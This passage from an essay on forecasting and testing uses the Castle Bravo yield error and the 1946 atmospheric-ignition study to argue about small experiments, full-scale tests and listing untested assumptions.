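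The same laboratory made both the Bravo forecast and the ignition calculation. An error as large as Bravo's, a factor of 2.5, would have exceeded the ignition calculation's margin of 1.6 but barely affected a shortfall of eight orders of magnitude. Ignition was easier to settle on paper because the physicists needed only a limit, whereas Bravo's designers needed an accurate figure.

### Half a gram of lithium

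If the usual explanation of Bravo is right, a laboratory experiment could have revealed the error without a full-scale test. The designers needed to know whether lithium-7 is inert or has a cross section of about 0.3 barns for producing tritium. The two hypotheses predict different yields for the bomb, but they also predict different results when neutrons strike a small sample in a laboratory. If Thomas's errors follow a bell curve, like the noise on the dial, his estimate alone favours the second hypothesis by about 11,000 to 1. Late in 1954 M. E. Wyman confirmed it by collecting the tritium and counting its radioactive decays, a method that works on samples of half a gram.

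The laboratory result applies to the bomb because a 14 MeV neutron that hits a lithium-7 nucleus is equally likely to produce tritium in either place, even though the explosion as a whole was a new regime. Oak Ridge relied on the same principle when it studied nitrogen without heating any air. If the usual explanation is right, the designers lacked a discriminating observation that they could have made in a laboratory.

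If the equations of state were at fault, the strong lesson has more support. These equations describe matter at extreme pressures and temperatures that perhaps no laboratory could produce in 1954. In that case some explosion may have been necessary, though any test that reached the same conditions would have been enough, even one with a smaller yield. If the fault lay in approximations the designers had to make because of the limits of 1954 computers, a perfect learner would have needed no test at all.

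Full-scale tests do have an advantage that small experiments lack, because they check every assumption together, including the ones nobody wrote down. Suppose a forecast depends on 50 separate assumptions, each 99% likely to be right. The chance that at least one is wrong is

$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 0.39$$

If an engineer checks three of them and finds them sound, that chance falls only to 38%. A full-scale test covers all 50, although it could still miss two errors that cancel each other out.

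### Listing what nobody has tested

One could argue in defence of Bravo's designers that people don't order a measurement unless they suspect they might be wrong. A physicist who is certain that lithium-7 is inert expects to learn nothing by measuring it, just as the landowner who was certain about her fertiliser saw no value in a trial.

But a person can notice that a number isn't based on a measurement without suspecting that it is wrong. The designers could have listed every isotope in the fuel, every kind of particle that would strike it and the energies involved, and marked which combinations anyone had measured. Whatever they believed about lithium-7, the list would have included "Lithium-7, neutrons, 14 MeV", with few or no measurements beside it. They could have become aware of the possibility just by combining things they already knew about.

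Konopinski and his colleagues had worked in much this way in 1946. They went through the constituents of air and set aside oxygen and the noble gases because their nuclei are more stable than nitrogen's. They left out nitrogen-15 because there is so little of it. They considered hydrogen from steam, and asked whether the products of one reaction could set off another. They gave a reason for each omission, and assumed the worst where they lacked data.

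The worst case is less obvious for a yield forecast. Treating lithium-7 as inert is a cautious assumption when planning for a bomb that might fizzle, but a reckless one when protecting people downwind. A list of assumptions should therefore record which mistake each one guards against.

Such a list would also be far too long to measure in full. The designers could have tried extreme values for each entry and measured only those that changed the forecast much. If Bates and Chadwick are right, and if the calculations of 1954 would have responded as the modern ones do, lithium-7 would not have been among them. The designers would have been justified in not measuring it, and the yield would still have surprised them. The list would also have included the equations of state, since the forecast had to use some, but listing them would not have given anyone a way to test them.

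A list also can't include what the people writing it can't describe. No one could ask a laboratory to test "some other less simple mode of burning." And people draw up a list with a particular question in mind. Wiescher and Langanke point out that the 1946 report didn't consider neutrons from a bomb turning nitrogen-14 into radioactive carbon-14. That reaction could not have ignited the air, but by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere.
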